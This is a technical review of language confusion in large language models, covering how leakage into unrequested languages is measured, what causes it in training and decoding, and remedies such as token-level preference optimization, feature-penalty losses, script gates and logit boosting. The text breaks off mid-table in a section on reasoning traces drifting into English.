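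*Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a translation test instead of the benchmark, because some of the benchmark's prompts call for a second language and its language identifier makes mistakes. Models translate sentences whose human translations contain no Latin letters, and any Latin letter in the output counts as an error. This can still wrongly penalize a name kept in its original spelling, but it excludes most sentences that need an English term.

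Language identifiers can easily confuse closely related languages. In the benchmark's 2024 results, eight models had an average monolingual LPR above 98%, and all eight scored lowest in Indonesian. It seems more likely that fastText sometimes mistook good Indonesian for Malay than that eight models from three companies share a weakness in Indonesian.

A check based on scripts avoids this mistake, but it misses leaks between languages that share a script. Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, asked Llama 3 8B to summarise news articles. In French, a script check flagged 0.24% of tokens, while fastText flagged 47.14% of lines. The script check could hardly distinguish French from English because they share an alphabet. In Russian, the script check flagged 80.66% of tokens and fastText flagged 93.83% of lines.

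The measured rate also depends on how much text the language identifier classifies at once. When the prompt explicitly asked for Hindi, Ukarapol and colleagues found that an average of 8.59% of lines were in the wrong language, but only 0.40% of responses were when fastText classified each response as a whole. An English opening such as "Here is a summary of the article:" before a long Hindi paragraph would produce this pattern.

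Stray words are easiest to find when they are written in another script. A program can look up the script of each character, so it can detect even a single Thai letter in an English answer. Finding a German word in a Spanish sentence requires identifying the language of individual words, which ordinary language identifiers don't do. Language models can label individual words, but Marchisio and colleagues cite F1 scores of 79 to 86 out of 100, which are too low for counting rare errors. Checking scripts is also less reliable when a language mixes them. Korean writers sometimes use Chinese characters, so Oh and colleagues left Chinese out of their count and may have missed some stray characters.

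Unrequested language in an answer can also look like a factual error. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, put a Hindi sentence before each of 500 English trivia questions. They wrote in the sentence that it was irrelevant and that the model should ignore it. Llama-3.1-8B still used Devanagari, the Hindi script, in 58.2% of its answers, while four other models did so in at most 1.2%.

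The usual scoring compares each answer with a list of accepted spellings. Llama's rate of wrong answers under this scoring (not counting "I don't know") rose from 41.6% without the Hindi sentence to 71.0% with it. Marwah and colleagues read the answers written in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and found 120 that were correct, such as "Colombia". Counting these as correct lowers the rate to 47.0%, so about four fifths of the apparent loss of knowledge was only a change of script.

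### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The original results of the Language Confusion Benchmark are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives averages in percent. The WPR averages cover only languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

| Model | LPR, monolingual | LPR, cross-lingual | WPR, monolingual | WPR, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 38.4 | 97.9 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
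| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 98.4 | 93.8 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 95.4 | 99.8 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 99.7 | 98.1 |

The older Llama models often answered in English even when the prompt was in another language. Llama 3.1 hardly ever did so on monolingual prompts, which suggests that the fault wasn't inherent in models of that size. Marchisio and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which helps explain where the fault came from. A model from Cohere, which also built the test, had the best cross-lingual score, though GPT-4o was only three points behind.

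By 2025, the best models had so few monolingual failures left that the benchmark could barely separate them. Zhang and colleagues, who worked with Alibaba's Qwen team, looked for single stray characters instead. They had models translate English sentences into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, and counted the translations with at least one Chinese or Japanese character, or at least one unwarranted Latin letter:

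| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

The percentages that Zhang and colleagues report are all consistent with a test of about 2,800 translations per model. If the test was that size, GPT-5-Chat produced Chinese or Japanese characters in 16 translations and DeepSeek in 19, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude produced them in none, though its true rate could be as high as about 0.1%. Qwen produced them in 64, clearly more than the others, and the researchers had no obvious reason to make their own team's model look bad.

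These figures aren't comparable with the 2024 figures, because translation is a different task and one wrong character is enough for a translation to fail. They're also weak evidence about Arabic words in English replies, because none of the translations were into English.

In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (June 2026), Philippy, Guo and colleagues ran the Language Confusion Benchmark with four worked examples in each prompt, varying the language of the examples independently of the language of the answer. They tested six models with at most 4 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. Line-level pass rates (LPRs) were lower when the answer was supposed to be in a language with a non-Latin script. However, examples in those languages leaked less into answers meant to be in another language than examples in Latin-script languages did. It made little difference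 how closely the example and answer languages were related.

Philippy and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.63 between how much confusion a language causes when it appears in examples and how much confusion occurs when the answer should be in that language. This fits poorly with their result on scripts, where languages with more confusion in their answers cause less of it when used in examples, so the correlation is a weak basis for choosing examples. But examples clearly affect the score, since a single example in another language cut Command R's monolingual LPR from 98.6% to 68.3% in the 2024 study.

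### A checklist for measuring leakage

- Write down the expected language of every prompt before running the model, and decide whether English terms count as errors. For mixed prompts, ask several speakers of the languages and drop the prompts on which they disagree.
- Collect enough answers. If a leak occurs in a fraction r of answers, about 3 ÷ r answers give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That means 600 answers for a rate of 0.5% and 30,000 for 0.01%. The Language Confusion Benchmark has only 100 monolingual prompts in Korean, so a model that leaks in 0.5% of Korean answers has a 61% chance of a perfect score. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a remedy has halved a rate of 0.5%, a tester needs about 9,400 answers from each version of the model.
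- Let the answers run to their normal length. The 2024 study stopped them at 100 tokens. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a leak, 1% of 100-token answers contain one, but 9.5% of 1,000-token answers do.
- Test at the temperature that the product uses, and again at 0. When Marchisio and colleagues raised Command R's temperature from 0.3 to 1, its monolingual WPR fell from 96.3% to 86.5%, and in Japanese from 93.9% to 74.5%. Low temperature doesn't rule out leaks, though. Llama-3.1-8B produced all its Devanagari answers at temperature 0.
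- Include long and complicated prompts. GPT-4o's cross-lingual LPR was 97.4% on one set of short prompts and 82.1% on the complex ones, which had a median length of 159 words. Length alone may not be the reason. Among the complex prompts, GPT-4's LPR fell from 89.3% on the shortest third to 71.8% on the longest, but Command R did worst on those of medium length.
- Keep the system prompt and any worked examples the same for every model, and publish them with the scores.
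- Score the reasoning trace and the final answer separately. A Chinese trace before a clean English answer is language mixing, not leakage. Count empty answers separately as well, because a model that uses up its tokens on reasoning and returns nothing would pass every check for foreign words.
- Grade correctness separately from language, with a grader that accepts a right answer in the wrong script.

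## Why answers slip into another language and how to correct it

The language a model uses to answer a Korean question, Korean or English, depends heavily on the languages in its post-training data. Marchisio and colleagues used the monolingual prompts from their Language Confusion Benchmark to test four models before and after instruction tuning. The table gives the percentage of answers with no line in the wrong language, averaged over Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese.

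| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 |

Meta's post-training almost eliminated same-language answers from these Llama models, while Cohere's made them nearly universal in the Command models. The base models' scores are slightly inflated because text in the right language passes even if it doesn't answer the request. Command R's base model often translated a request instead of answering it. The two companies' post-training methods also differ in many ways besides language, so this comparison doesn't prove that the data were responsible.

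A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Marchisio and colleagues trained one version of the Command R base model only on English and another on a mixture of languages, which was 90% English for instruction tuning and 50% English for preference tuning. The base model passed the line check on 86.2% of monolingual prompts. English-only training lowered this to 77.8% after instruction tuning and 74.3% after preference tuning. Training on the mixture raised it to 98.3% after instruction tuning and 98.9% after preference tuning.

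Training on the mixed data nearly eliminated lines in the wrong language, but it made stray words about five times as common. Among answers with no wrong-language lines, the share containing a stray word rose from 1.3% for the base model to 4.5% after multilingual instruction tuning and 6.6% after multilingual preference tuning.

Multilingual data also made no difference when an English prompt asked for an answer in another language. After instruction tuning, the English-only version passed the line check on 78.3% of these prompts and the multilingual version on 78.2%. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that this task mainly requires following an English instruction such as "Reply in French", which English data can teach. Post-training can therefore cause leakage, leave it in place or fix it, depending on the data and the kind of leakage.

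### How much non-English data it takes

A few hundred examples in a language can be enough to get a model to answer mostly in that language when prompted in it. Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025), in *Got Compute, but No Data*, tuned Poro 34B, a base model trained on English, Finnish and code, on about 4,700 English conversations and varying shares of a set of 4,400 Finnish translations. With no translations, the model answered 47% of Finnish prompts in Finnish. With a tenth of them, about 9% of the training data, it answered 90% in Finnish. With 40% or more of the translations, the figure stayed between 94.9% and 96.3%, and differences that small could be chance in a test of 510 prompts.

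Most of the remaining errors were instead Finnish answers with some English, German or other text mixed in. These made up 19 of the 22 answers that the language identifier rejected from the model trained on all the Finnish data. The model also tended to mix English and Finnish when a prompt asked for JSON or XML. Zosa and colleagues think this happened because their translation software left code blocks, including English comments, untranslated.

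Fine-tuning can also improve a model's answers in languages that the new data don't include. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on sets of 3,200 conversations, replacing 200 English conversations for each language they added. A language model graded the answers for helpfulness, and any answer in the wrong language got the lowest score. Scores rose sharply with the second language and levelled off with the third, even for languages absent from the fine-tuning data. This makes sense if the model learns a general rule, because a Spanish answer to a Spanish question fits "answer in the user's language" but not "answer in English".

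However, the model must already be able to write in the language. Kew and colleagues read the answers in languages that were rare in the model's original training data, such as Icelandic, and found them mostly nonsensical, although they passed language identification. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024) reports gains from as few as 40 examples in 11 languages, but it measures how well models follow instructions in general, not only which language they use.

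Adding another language to the training data does not necessarily make a model worse in English. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) carried out 220 fine-tuning runs on mathematics and API calls. Adding a copy of the data translated into one other language raised median English accuracy by 3.4 percentage points in mathematics and 0.9 in API calls. The bilingual runs had twice as many examples, though the extra ones were translations of the same tasks. The study measured accuracy, so it does not show whether multilingual data affects how often answers slip into another language.

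Training data can teach a model to answer in the wrong language even when the data is nominally in the right one. *PolyFact* (2026) describes fine-tuning on factual questions in many languages. Many of the answers used English names for people, companies and places because the underlying database had no local ones. Training on these answers made wrong-language answers more common when the answer was a proper noun.

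If both answers in a preference pair are in the same language, the model may learn nothing from the pair about which language to use. When Zosa and colleagues applied DPO to such pairs, the Poro model followed instructions better, but the share of Finnish answers stayed at about 95%.

### What happens at a confusion point

A single token can determine whether an answer slips into the wrong language. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) took answers from Llama 3 8B and replaced the token at the confusion point, the position where an answer switches language, with the one a multilingually tuned version of the model would have produced. The share of answers with no line in the wrong language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. The tuned version itself reached 96.8%, so correcting one token often wasn't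 enough to keep the original model in the right language.

Switches tend to occur where several tokens are plausible. Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 Chinese answers from Command R and found nine points where the language switched. The sampler chose from an average of 3.6 tokens at these points and 1.6 elsewhere. At one of them, the English word "called" was the third most likely token, with a 22% chance of being chosen. Nine points are a small sample, but the pattern suggests greedy decoding as an easy remedy, since it always takes the most probable token.

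That remedy fails when the wrong token is the most probable one. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B translate sentences, the wrong-language token ranked first at 56.74% of confusion points. A token in the correct language, though not necessarily the right word, was among the top three at 99.29% of them. Both percentages would fit a sample of 141 points, with 80 and 140 cases respectively.

Greedy decoding prevents a language switch when the wrong-language token is the second most probable, but guarantees one when it is the most probable. Suppose a wrong-language token has a probability of 60% at one position and 40% at another. Random sampling produces one error on average across the two positions, and greedy decoding always produces one. In Zhang and colleagues' test, greedy decoding lowered the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.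 It helped Command R more. Among that model's monolingual answers with no line in the wrong language, the share with a stray word fell from 13.5% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0, which suggests that most of its stray words came from less probable tokens.

Part of the reason that wrong-language tokens rank so high is the way models score tokens. The score of token i, called its logit, comes from comparing the model's internal state h with a stored vector eᵢ for that token:

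logitᵢ = length of h × length of eᵢ × cosine of the angle between them

If two tokens' vectors have the same positive cosine with the model's internal state, the token with the longer vector gets the higher logit. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 4.6% of Latin-script tokens and 0.14% of tokens in other scripts, such as Arabic and Thai. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, dividing each logit by the length of the token's vector removed the unwanted tokens from the top ten. Vector length can't explain every switch, because models also confuse English and Chinese, whose tokens both tend to have long vectors.

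Nie and colleagues tracked the predicted language inside Llama 3 8B by converting the internal state after each layer into token predictions, using prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Turkish. English tokens dominated the middle layers even when the answer came out in the right language. In correct answers, the requested language overtook English in the last few layers, but it did not do so immediately before a confusion point.

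*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, examines how the unwanted language appears in a model's internal state. The team trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break this state into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Some features respond mainly to one language. In all five models tested, when answers switched unexpectedly to Chinese, the Chinese feature grew stronger over the preceding tokens and peaked at the switch.

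To test whether the feature causes the switch, the team subtracted it from the internal state x at the token just before:

x′ = x − λd

Here d is the direction of the feature and λ sets how much of it to remove. Removing more of the feature led to fewer switches into Chinese, while removing the feature for an unrelated language had almost no effect. The feature therefore helps cause the switches, but the experiment doesn't show which training data or reward made it too strong.

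### Training against mixed answers

Ordinary instruction tuning shows the model only good answers. Preference tuning can also show it the error, by pairing a preferred clean answer with a rejected version that contains foreign words. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) does this with ORPO, a method that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and penalizes the rejected one. After training, two small models assigned much lower probabilities to mixed answers than to clean ones, and the gap was wider than with the other methods tested. This gap doesn't measure how often the models mix languages in their own answers.

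Choo and colleagues compared several training methods on their four small models, again accepting English words in one set of experiments and counting them as errors in another. The table gives the average percentage of clean answers, those with no word in an unintended language, over five leakage tests, and the average accuracy over ten other tests:

| Method | Clean, English allowed | Accuracy | Clean, English an error | Accuracy |
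|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 96.68 | 58.35 | 63.27 | 58.24 |
| Instruction tuning | 99.14 | 50.71 | 47.20 | 50.71 |
| DPO | 98.31 | 55.94 | 72.73 | 54.60 |
| ORPO | 97.27 | 55.12 | 69.75 | 54.61 |
| TLPO | 99.19 | 58.08 | 77.59 | 56.17 |

Instruction tuning was very effective when English was allowed, but it lowered accuracy by more than seven points. On grade-school mathematics in English, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.4%. The accuracy figures are the same whether or not English was allowed, so Choo and colleagues probably trained one set of models and scored it twice. Those models used more English words after training than before, presumably because the training answers contained them. These results are a reason not to fine-tune a finished assistant on a general multilingual dataset. They don't contradict the good results from including other languages when first turning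 a base model into an assistant.

DPO and ORPO did less damage but still lowered scores by two to four points. Zhang and colleagues also found that ORPO reduced accuracy on INCLUDE, a multilingual knowledge test, from 61.4% to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.1% to 43.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. A likely reason is that both methods score whole answers. A rejected answer may have one foreign word among 200 good ones, and training can make the good words less likely too.

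Choo and colleagues also tried GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a clean answer and −1 for a mixed one. The answers became shorter during training, and they left the method out of their comparison. A shorter answer has fewer chances to contain a foreign word, so the reward may have encouraged short answers as well as clean ones.

Their own method, token-level policy optimization (TLPO), trains only on the position where the language changes:

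1. The model answers a prompt. If the answer is clean, the algorithm skips it. Otherwise, it finds the first token in a wrong language.
2. It takes the 16 most probable tokens at that position, including the wrong one.
3. It extends each candidate by three tokens, because a single character can take up to four tokens, and checks whether the resulting text is in an acceptable language. This determines the candidate's reward.
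4. It raises the probability of the acceptable candidates and lowers that of the others, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The size of each change depends on an advantage, as in GRPO, but TLPO weights it by the token's original probability:

advantage of token i = pᵢ × (rᵢ − μ) ÷ Z

Here pᵢ is the token's probability, rᵢ its reward and μ the probability-weighted average reward. Z scales the advantages so their absolute values sum to 1. Suppose that, in a Korean answer, the next token has a 50% chance of being a particular Chinese token and 30% and 10% chances of being either of two Korean ones. With rewards of 0 for Chinese and 1 for Korean, μ is 0.4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.44, and the advantages are −0.5, +0.375 and +0.125. The Korean tokens' advantages have the same three-to-one ratio as their probabilities, so the update favours Korean without changing which Korean token is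 more likely.

Wrong-language tokens outside the top 16 also became less likely, although the algorithm had given them no reward. TLPO lost only 0.3 points of accuracy when English was allowed but about two points when it wasn't. Developers have to choose between these rules in advance because TLPO can't distinguish useful English terms from needless ones.

### Editing neurons and features

Nie and colleagues corrected Llama 3 8B without further training by switching off some of its neurons, the small units whose outputs add up to the model's internal state. They measured each neuron's importance by how much it raised the log-probability of the wrong token at confusion points. They then picked the 100 neurons whose importance had dropped most in a multilingually tuned version of the model. Setting these to zero raised the average share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%. Switching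 off the neurons that were most often important did not help, probably because many of them have other uses.

The edit reduced general ability only slightly. Accuracy on a test of logical inference fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, and accuracy on sentiment classification barely changed. Results varied widely by language, reaching 97.1% for Portuguese but only 40.3% for Korean. The model with multilingual tuning averaged about 98%, though Nie and colleagues describe the edit as matching it for most languages. Finding the neurons to edit also requires that tuned model, so anyone able to make the edit already has a better alternative. The tuned model sometimes added HTML tags to its answers, apparently because of its training data, a problem the edited model didn't have. Nie and colleagues don't report how the edit affects legitimate foreign words.

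Steering, a gentler approach, adds a vector for the desired language to the model's internal state. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) derive such vectors from parallel texts. In tests covering 18 languages, they report fewer slips into the wrong language, without the loss of task performance seen with earlier steering methods.

Both approaches have to intervene every time the model runs. The Qwen team's SASFT builds the correction into the weights during instruction tuning by adding a second term to the training loss:

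total loss = ordinary loss + λ × max(0, f − α)

Here f is the strength of the unwanted language's feature, and α is that feature's average strength in text of the language being written. For example, when training on English text, the method penalises the Chinese feature only when it is stronger than its average in English text. *SASFT* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it cut unexpected switches by more than 50% on five models.

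Some results in *Qwen-Scope* show a smaller reduction. With the larger of two training sets, Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese in 0.81% of its answers after ordinary tuning and 0.22% after SASFT. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 0.96% and 0.66%. *Qwen-Scope* reports that general performance held up. Most changes were small, but Qwen3-8B lost 2.1 points on a knowledge test (MMLU) and 2.9 on a commonsense test (HellaSwag), while gaining 2.4 on a coding test. The leakage tests use only prompts whose answers shouldn't contain the unwanted language, so they don't show whether SASFT also suppresses a Chinese word that the user needs.

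### Filtering tokens during decoding

A decoding filter alters the token probabilities just before sampling and leaves the model itself unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' Language Confusion Gate is a small network that takes the model's internal state as input and predicts which kinds of script may come next. It sorts tokens into four groups: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and everything else.

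Zhang and colleagues train the gate on the model's own predictions. For each position in about 78,000 training texts, they divide the logits by the lengths of the token vectors, take the top candidates and record the candidates' scripts, which the gate learns to predict. During use, the gate blocks a script only if the software might otherwise sample a token from it, and it always allows the script of the preceding text. It blocks nothing when none of the model's likely candidates belong to an allowed script.

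The table gives the percentage of translations with unwanted characters, without and with the gate:

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 → 0.0 | 4.4 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 0.1 | 12.1 → 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 → 0.4 | 8.4 → 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.0 → 0.5 |

Translation quality stayed the same or rose slightly. Qwen3-30B solved 79.4% of coding problems in Arabic and Hebrew on the first attempt, down from 80.6%, while the open model GPT-OSS improved by 0.3 points.

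The gate allowed 86.7% of the cases where human annotators judged that Qwen3-8B had used English appropriately in a translation. Blocking the rest would be annoying in technical writing. In a set of sentences where English terms can be appropriate, the gate reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing Latin letters from 46.3% to 25.9%, below the 38.4% for the reference translations.

The gate can't separate Spanish from English, because both use the Latin script. It also never blocks scripts in its "everything else" group, which are assumed to appear rarely in English or Chinese text. That group includes Arabic, so the gate would not have blocked the Arabic words that ChatGPT users found in English replies.

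Language-Aware Token Boosting, by Ukarapol and colleagues, is simpler and requires no training. It adds a constant α to the logits of all tokens in the desired script, along with numbers, special characters and the token that ends the answer. This multiplies their odds against all other tokens by e^α, or about 20 when α = 3, for example, without changing their probabilities relative to each other. With that boost, if Korean tokens have a combined probability of 40% and English ones 60%, Korean rises to 93%. If Korean starts at 5%, it rises only to 51%.

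The boost is just as strong where an English word is correct, such as "Python" in a Korean sentence. An adaptive version therefore acts only when the best token in the desired script and the best one outside it have similar probabilities. If the model gives "Python" a probability of 95%, the adaptive version leaves it alone. It also fails to correct a mistaken English word with the same probability, because it uses only the probabilities to decide when to act.

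Ukarapol and colleagues tested both versions on news summaries by Llama 3 8B. The table compares them with a prompt that names the language, as percentages of lines in the wrong language:

| Language | Prompt names the language | Plain boosting | Adaptive boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 4.10 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Chinese | 9.69 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Korean | 30.79 | 9.98 | 10.12 |
| Thai | 9.80 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
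| French | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The summaries overlapped with the reference texts about as much as before, or slightly more. Plain boosting didn't slow the model measurably, but the adaptive version slowed it from 1,146 to 838 tokens per second. French gained little, partly because it had few errors left and partly because boosting the Latin script favours English as much as French.

*Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a variant that also penalises tokens from competing languages, without banning them. The variant starts only after the first few tokens, because answers in less common languages often begin with a repeated prompt or template fragments.

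Standard decoding settings are less effective. Beam search develops several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable. In monolingual tests of Command R, using ten continuations reduced the share of answers with a stray word from another language from 2.2% to 1.0%, counting only answers with no line in the wrong language. But a more probable answer isn't always in the language the user requested. When an English prompt asked for another language, the share of answers with no line in the wrong language fell from 74.1% to 68.4%.

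### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what the developer can change and on whether the model answers in the wrong language or mixes stray words from another language into the right one. Faults in the serving software must be repaired there, and none of these methods can replace that repair.

Developers who can retrain the model should start with the instruction data. It should include a few hundred good examples in each important language, or in at least two or three languages if data are scarce. The examples should cover requests for JSON and other formats, and be checked for English names and comments left untranslated. Developers should also use multilingual preference data and then measure stray words separately, since these may increase while whole-answer errors disappear. If they do increase, TLPO is worth trying because it has the best published balance between clean answers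 and accuracy among the training methods that Choo and colleagues compared. English can be treated as acceptable unless users object to it. The tests cover models of at most 8 billion parameters, so developers with larger models should run a small trial first.

**If you can alter decoding but not the weights,** the right filter depends on the script. Boosting suits a product that always answers in one known language with its own script, such as Thai. The gate is better for a product that serves many languages and needs English terms, if the unwanted text is Chinese, Japanese or Latin. For stray Arabic in English answers, boosting Latin tokens is more promising, but the software must turn it off when the user asks for Arabic. Neither filter helps with English words in Spanish answers. Lowering the temperature is worth trying because it adds no computation, but even greedy decoding can't remove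 a wrong-language token that ranks first. If the deployed model uses compressed weights, it should also be tested at higher precision, because Marchisio and colleagues found more leakage in Command R+ when they reduced its weights to 4 bits.

**If you can only change the prompt,** it helps to name the language you want. In Ukarapol and colleagues' test, this cut the share of lines in the wrong language from 93.8% to 4.1% for Russian and from 99.6% to 30.8% for Korean. It also helps to put the request in its own sentence. Command R wrote every line in the right language on about 85% of prompts with a separate instruction such as "Reply in Turkish", but on only 69% when the language was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean". A worked example can help when the prompt and answer are in different languages. It raised Command R's pass rate on such prompts from 68.1% to 82.9%, but made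 the model worse when the prompt and answer were in the same language.

Prompts do much less to prevent stray characters. When Zhang and colleagues explained language confusion to Qwen3-8B in the prompt, with an example of a mistake and its correction, the share of translations with Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%. A developer who can't change the model or its decoding can still check each finished answer for unexpected scripts and request a new one if any appear. If 1% of answers contain stray characters and each attempt is independent, one retry reduces the rate to 0.01%. The real gain will be smaller, because a prompt that produced stray characters once is more likely than average to do so again.

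## Language mixing inside reasoning, and whether to suppress it

A model can reason in a language other than the user's even when its final answer is in the user's language. In alternation, the reasoning trace switches back and forth between languages. For example, a model working in Chinese might write the English word "undefined" when it notices a division by zero, then continue in Chinese. In drift, the whole trace shifts to the language that dominated the model's training data, usually English, and stays there. Given an Arabic word problem about duck eggs, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Thinking did the calculation in English and then answered in Arabic.

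Researchers disagree about whether developers should suppress either pattern. Users can more easily read and check a trace in their own language, and foreign text in the trace might carry over into the answer. But if switching languages helps a model reach correct answers, suppressing it makes the model less accurate.

### Alternation between Chinese and English

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted language switches in reasoning traces for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems at high-school to early university level. They posed each problem in Chinese and in English, and excluded formulas and variable names from the count. The table gives their results for the Chinese versions.

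| Model | Post-training | Problems with a switch (%) | Text not in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction and preference tuning | 8.8 | 0.23 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 77.4 | 4.28 |
| QwQ-32B | The same, in a later release | 29.2 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction and preference tuning | 8.4 | 0.08 |
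| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 10.9 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning with a language reward, plus fine-tuning | 27.1 | 0.38 |

None of these models switched languages in more than 0.6% of problems on the English versions. Even QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched about seven times per Chinese problem, wrote over 95% of its text in Chinese.

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the decisive stage. The Qwen family fits this well, but the DeepSeek family doesn't. R1-Zero is the purest case of this training in the table, yet it switched languages in only slightly more problems than V3 and in fewer than R1, which DeepSeek had trained to keep to one language. Li and colleagues suggest that their use of greedy decoding, which can hide switches, may explain this. They call their conclusion preliminary because the finished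 models differ in several training stages.

They also followed one training run, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with GRPO. The share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 86% after 1,200 steps and 100% after 1,800, which is better evidence than a comparison of finished models.

The reason for the rise is less clear. Li and colleagues argue that mixed responses were more often correct, so GRPO strengthened them. If each response scored 0 or 1, their reported averages are consistent with 128 responses per checkpoint. The implied counts at the start are 14 correct out of 32 mixed responses and 27 out of 96 single-language responses. After 600 steps, they are 49 of 74 and 22 of 54. After 1,200 steps, they are 61 of 110 and 11 of 18, which puts single-language responses ahead, though 18 responses are too few to support a conclusion.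 The averages also appear to pool responses to different problems, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same problem. Mixed responses may therefore have scored higher early on because mixing was more common on easier problems.

Many of the switches in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces look useful. The most common kind was a switch to a short phrase that is more precise or compact in the other language. For example, "undefined" is one token in English, while its two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. Other switches introduced technical names such as "Pythagorean identity". Stock phrases like "wait a minute" and "Final Answer" also appeared in English, perhaps because the model had copied them from its fine-tuning data. Sometimes the model changed language completely when it was stuck, but it still often failed to solve the problem.

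### What happens when software blocks the switches

To test whether switching languages helps, Li and colleagues gave QwQ-32B-Preview Chinese problems and blocked English words in its output. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 90.6% to 85.0%, a net loss of 28 problems that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

On Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model instead did better when it could write only Chinese. Li and colleagues think this is because the model is stronger in Chinese on these questions, which probably appeared mostly in Chinese in its training data. Without any blocking, it solved 87.7% of them in Chinese and 84.3% in English, a difference of only about four questions.

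Blocking may also do harm by forcing the model off its most likely continuation mid-sentence, which could disrupt the reasoning whatever language the blocked word was in. A fair control would block equally likely Chinese words and measure the loss. The 5.6-point loss is therefore specific to banning English in a model that has learned to use it. A model trained from the start to reason only in Chinese might lose less.

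Since some switches help and others hurt, Li and colleagues built a probe, a small network that predicts which is which:

1. At a position where the model switches language, or could plausibly do so, the software generates the rest of the response twice, once with the switch and once without.
2. The switch counts as beneficial if only the version with it reaches the correct answer, harmful if only the version without it does, and neutral otherwise.
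3. The probe learns to predict this label from the model's internal state at that position. It also receives the direction of the switch, whether the model made it unprompted, and how undecided the model is between the two languages.
4. When the model later solves new problems, the software blocks switches that the probe predicts to be harmful and forces ones that it predicts to be beneficial.

The measure of indecision is

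indecision = (p_en + p_zh) × H

where p_en and p_zh are the total probabilities of English and Chinese tokens, and H is the entropy, in bits, of those two probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. If each language has 50%, the indecision is 1. If each has 5% and symbols have the rest, it is 0.1. If English has 99% and Chinese 1%, it is 0.08. Only positions where both languages are likely get a high value.

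Of the 2,670 switches that Li and colleagues labelled on the Gaokao questions, 76% made no difference, 14% helped and 10% hurt. Some of these labels must be due to chance, because changing any token can change the rest of a long trace. The probe raised accuracy by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random splits of the problems. Each test split held a fifth of the problems, so the gains amount to about 1.6 problems out of 100 and less than one out of 24. These gains are too small to establish that a probe can choose switches well, and they only weakly support the paper's description of mixing as a deliberate strategy.

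### Drift into English during training

Drift has a larger effect, and the evidence for its cause is stronger. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls it cross-lingual collapse. The study translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into five languages and used GRPO to train small models on the translations, rewarding correct answers in any language. In the main example, Llama 3.2 3B was trained on Ukrainian problems, and between steps 100 and 250 its traces went from mostly Ukrainian to almost entirely English. Its accuracy jumped over the same steps.

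The table shows accuracy and the share of words in the language of the problem, before and after training, both in percent.

| Model | Language | Accuracy | Words in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
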